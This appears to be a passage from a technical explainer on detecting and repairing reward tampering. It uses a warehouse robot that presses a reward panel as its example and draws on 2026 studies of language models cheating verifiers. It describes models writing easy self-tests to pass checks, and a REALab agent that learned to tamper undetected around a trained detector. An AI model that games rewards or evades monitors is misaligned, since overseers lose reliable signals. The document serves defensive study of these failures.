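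Targeted audits can't find a fault that the head hasn't learned yet, so some audits should remain random. If the builder uses 240 of 300 audits on the highest-ranked states, the 60 random audits still have a 45% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of episodes.

### False alarms

The counter also makes mistakes. If it misses one parcel in 1,000, about 5% of episodes without tampering will show a gap of at least 1, so an alarm that goes off at any gap would do so about 15 times in 300 audits. An alarm that requires a gap of at least 5 would almost never go off by mistake and would still detect a single press.

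Real discoveries are harder to handle. If the robot brings an urgent parcel worth 10 from the forgotten shelf, the dock counts one parcel, so the gap is 9, almost the same as for a press. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models, where genuine and exploitative answers can both receive a high reward. Its auditor therefore examines the reward model's internal representations instead of the reward alone.

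In the warehouse, a person can go to the shelf and look. She finds a parcel with an urgent label and changes the dock's records so that such parcels count as 10. A false alarm of this kind takes one inspection to resolve, whereas screening with the old reward model would keep rejecting the discovery.

### Audits during online training

Several experiments from 2026 test audits of language models during training. These models don't plan with a reward head, but their builders also have to decide which rewarded behaviour to check and what to do about the cases they catch.

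In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems from LeetCode. A lenient check accepted answers that passed either the problem's tests or a test function the model had written itself, so the model could cheat by writing an easy test function. A stricter check ran the real tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16. Each run started from a model that cheated in 24.2% of its answers and lasted 40 steps. Each method was run with three random seeds.

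Li and colleagues sent about a third of the accepted answers to the stricter check and penalised the cheats it caught. When they chose individual answers at random, the model still cheated in 46% to 56% of its answers over the last ten steps, compared with 53% without any audits. When they audited whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest answers had passed, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps, with about half as many audits. A cheat that passes while most of its group fails scores far above the group's average, so training reinforces it most strongly.

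The targeted method still needed enough audits. It succeeded in both seeds when a fifth of accepted answers were audited, but with a tenth it failed in both, leaving cheating at 40% and 45%.

These are failures to correct the model, which takes far more audits than detecting a problem. In the first five steps, about 45% of the audits of randomly chosen groups caught a cheat, so a builder who only wanted to know whether to stop training would have found out almost immediately.

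The same difference applies to the reward head. Suppose random audits cover 1% of the presses, and the builder changes the reward of each audited press to 0. The other 99% still have a reward of 10, so a head that averages in raw units predicts 9.9. To bring the average down to 0, the builder would have to set the reward of each audited press to −990.

Li and colleagues tested two corrections that scale up the effect of each audit in this way. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, both reduced cheating, but accuracy on held-out problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. For one of the two, further runs linked the lower accuracy to the randomness of the corrections and the way the audits were spread across groups. The warehouse builder has a simpler option, because once one audit has exposed the panel, she can find every press in the buffer by its position and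 action and correct them all.

Auditing a random sample of answers can be enough if the correction is strong. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite strings of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then adjusted the training gradient to make audited errors less likely, without slowing the rise in accepted answers. When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% of the answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. The task offered one obvious way to cheat, so a quarter may not be enough on other tasks.

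*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the large-scale training of two language models, describes regular audits of stored trajectories. The developers used the findings to repair the training environments. A separate grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, but this figure excludes any that the grader missed.

Li et al. and Moya et al. both assume that an audit gives the right answer. Li et al. warn that a strict check with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots. The warehouse has the same problem if the robot can affect the parcel count.

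### Learning about a state from outside it

An audit works because somebody learns the panel's reward without relying on the reading there. In their paper on corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues build this idea into the learning process through decoupled feedback. Instead of the reward of its current state $s$, the agent receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s')\rangle,$$

where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is its reward as observed from $s$. The observation may be blank if $s'$ can't be judged from there. A person who occasionally gives the agent a careful rating of some situation provides this kind of feedback.

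Suppose that at most $q$ states produce false observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the intended reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the observations are correct because at most $q$ can be false.

In the warehouse example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at most one place gives false observations. Pressing has a reward of 1 when observed from the panel, but 0 when observed from the belt, because no parcel arrives. Either observation could be false. A third observation, from the loading dock, also gives 0, so the true reward must be 0, because at most one of the three places can be wrong.

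If an agent maximises its estimate of the intended reward under these conditions, its average regret per step falls to 0 in the long run. Learning may still be slow, since the proof's bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to cross the environment.

The majority rule also applies to the audit. With three parcel counters, the audit can tolerate one that gives false counts, but only if the counters fail independently. If all three write to a database that the panel can change, one press of the panel falsifies all three counts and the builder sees no gap.

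### Decoupled approval and the REALab experiments

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval, without planning ahead.

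Suppose the robot is at the panel and is equally likely to press it or walk back to its parcels. The supervisor rates pressing 0 and walking back 1, but each press adds 10 to the rating that arrives with it. If the robot receives ratings only for the action it takes, pressing scores 10 and walking back scores 1. With independent queries, half of the ratings for each action arrive during a press, which raises both averages by 5. Pressing then scores 5 and walking back scores 6, so the intended difference of 1 remains.

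The proof for policy gradients generalises this example. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount added in the state $s'$ that follows. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

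The last factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so tampering doesn't change the expected update.

This requires that tampering add the same amount to the rating of every query. The warehouse panel instead replaces the reading with 10. The averages become 5 for pressing and 5.5 for walking back, so walking back, the right action, still rates higher, but by half the margin. That margin approaches zero as the robot gets closer to pressing all the time. A panel that inflated only the ratings of queries about pressing would defeat the method. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

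Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulator that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver feedback through a channel that the agent can't affect. REALab stores it in a register, which encodes a number as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The simulator records both the number it wrote and the number the agent read, so tampering can be measured directly. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered if the two numbers ever differed by more than 10.

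In the Unlock Door task, the agent can collect small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a room with an apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The approval ratings came from the value estimates of an agent that had trained on secure rewards. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and the results are averages over two seeds.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
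|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it gained nothing by it. The best decoupled agent disturbed them no more often. Much of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to seek out a register. The agents without decoupling tampered only when they came across a register on the way to apples. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering by more than half.

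None of these agents plans with a learned model, and training on approval removes the long-range planning that makes such a model useful. A planner could still use decoupling by training its reward head on a person's ratings of situations the robot is not in, so that the panel reading would not directly affect the head.

A reward check can fail when an agent trains against it, as the tampering detector in the table did. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output and ended any episode the detector flagged. This agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

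The builder should therefore use the parcel count to trigger a halt in training and keep it out of the reward. If she keeps adjusting the robot until the alarm stops, she creates a weaker form of the same pressure, so she should keep at least one check that she doesn't use for tuning.

### Planting a tampered state

To find out whether a particular agent is protected, a builder can plant a tampered state that does no harm and see what happens. Language-model researchers already use planted faults. Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, embed known reward hacks in text games so that a program can record with certainty whether a model uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks, using a wrapper through which all of the model's actions pass. For the warehouse, a wrapper around a simulator could add 10 to the reading whenever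 the robot presses a dummy button. The test then runs as follows:

1. Train the agent with the button switched off until its performance is stable. Save all its networks and the replay buffer.
2. Switch the button on and start two copies from the saved state, as in the test for estimating $g$, but force only one of them to press the button. The other is the control.
3. Let both copies act and train as usual, with every safeguard running. At regular intervals, record the predicted reward for a press, the number of presses per 1,000 steps and the number of parcels delivered.
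4. Record how many steps pass between the forced press and the check's alarm.
5. Repeat the test with different random seeds, and discard the copies afterwards so that the real robot never trains on the planted reward.

The control run is necessary because random exploration can corrupt the feedback of an agent that has no incentive to tamper, as Kumar and colleagues point out. They recommend comparing both feedback corruption and task performance with a baseline agent's.

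| Predicted reward for a press | Presses compared with the control | Alarm | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near 0 | No more | No | The head missed this event but may learn from the next one |
| Rises | No more | Yes or no | The planner stayed away in spite of the prediction |
| Rises | More | Yes | The check works, after the measured delay |
| Rises | More | No | The agent is unprotected |

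The delay depends on how the builder chooses her audits. If she audits a random 1% of episodes and the robot visits the button in 1% of episodes, she first catches a visit after 10,000 episodes on average. If the robot visits in every episode, she catches it after 100 on average. If she instead audits the highest-ranked state every 1,000 steps, she finds the button within 1,000 steps of when it reaches the top of the ranking.

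A few successful runs are weak evidence. If the robot makes no extra presses in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The builder should also vary the fault, for example with a button that works only sometimes, a reading that rises slowly, or a scanner that reports parcels that don't exist.

### Repairing the robot

When a real alarm turns out to be caused by tampering, the builder should immediately stop all online updates and switch the robot to a scripted delivery round. This is because every further update may train on more presses, and a system that keeps only its most recent checkpoints could overwrite the last clean one. Somebody has to disconnect the panel before the robot learns online again, or another random press can restart the loop.

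She then needs to know when the trouble began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that someone who compares only the start and end of a training run can mistake the moment a shortcut becomes obvious for the moment it first appears. In its three successful case studies, an automated investigator surveyed the whole run, found two points between which the behaviour had changed, and narrowed the interval. For the robot, a complete log shows the first press directly. This log has to be separate from the replay buffer, which may have already dropped that transition.

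The builder then cleans the buffer by finding all presses, along with any neighbouring steps over which reward smoothing has spread the 10, and either deleting them or relabelling them with their intended reward. Relabelling is better if she trusts the independent measurement. If she deletes the presses, one from a later accident would be the only press in the buffer, and the head could learn the 10 again. With 1,000 relabelled presses in the buffer, one new reading of 10 raises their average reward to only 0.01, far below the 0.068 that would draw the robot away. This protection lasts until the relabelled presses leave the buffer.

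Cleaning the buffer doesn't undo what the networks have already learned. The toy reward head from earlier had a weight of 0 for being beside the panel and a weight of 10 for pressing. Training on the cleaned buffer never changes the weight for pressing, because none of the remaining transitions involves a press. The head keeps predicting 10 for a press, so the planner can send the agent back to the panel even if it never presses by accident again.

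Restoring the reward head alone isn't enough either, because the value function's estimate for the panel is still 1,000. Each one-step update there replaces the old estimate $V$ with $0 + 0.99V$. Lowering the estimate from 1,000 to 3.7, the value of walking back to the parcels, takes about 560 such updates.

These updates also have to cover the panel. DreamerV3 starts imagined rollouts from replayed states, so deleting the panel's transitions removes the best starting points for rollouts that could correct the panel's estimated value.

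MuZero's buffer also stores the results of past searches, and the policy trains on them. The steps on the way to the panel contain no inflated reward, so a builder who looks only for presses will miss them. Training on the search results stored for those steps still reinforces walking towards the panel, so the builder has to delete or recompute those results as well.

She should therefore restore the reward head, value function, policy and world model from a single checkpoint saved before the first press. Using one checkpoint keeps the reward head matched to the world model whose internal states it was trained on. She should also restore the optimiser's running averages and any statistics used to scale returns from that checkpoint. Legitimate deliveries made after the accident are still valid data, so the restored robot can train on them and recover some of the lost progress.

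If no clean checkpoint exists, the builder can reset the networks, as Nikishin and colleagues did, but only after she has cleaned the buffer.

Finally, the builder retests the robot before it returns to unsupervised work. The predicted reward for a press should be below 0.068, and the predicted value of being among the parcels should be near 5, not 740. If she finds no unexplained gap in the parcel count across 300 randomly chosen episodes, she can be 95% confident that the robot visits the panel in fewer than 1% of episodes. She should also repeat the planted-button test on a copy, because an agent restored from an old checkpoint is the same one that the first accident corrupted.
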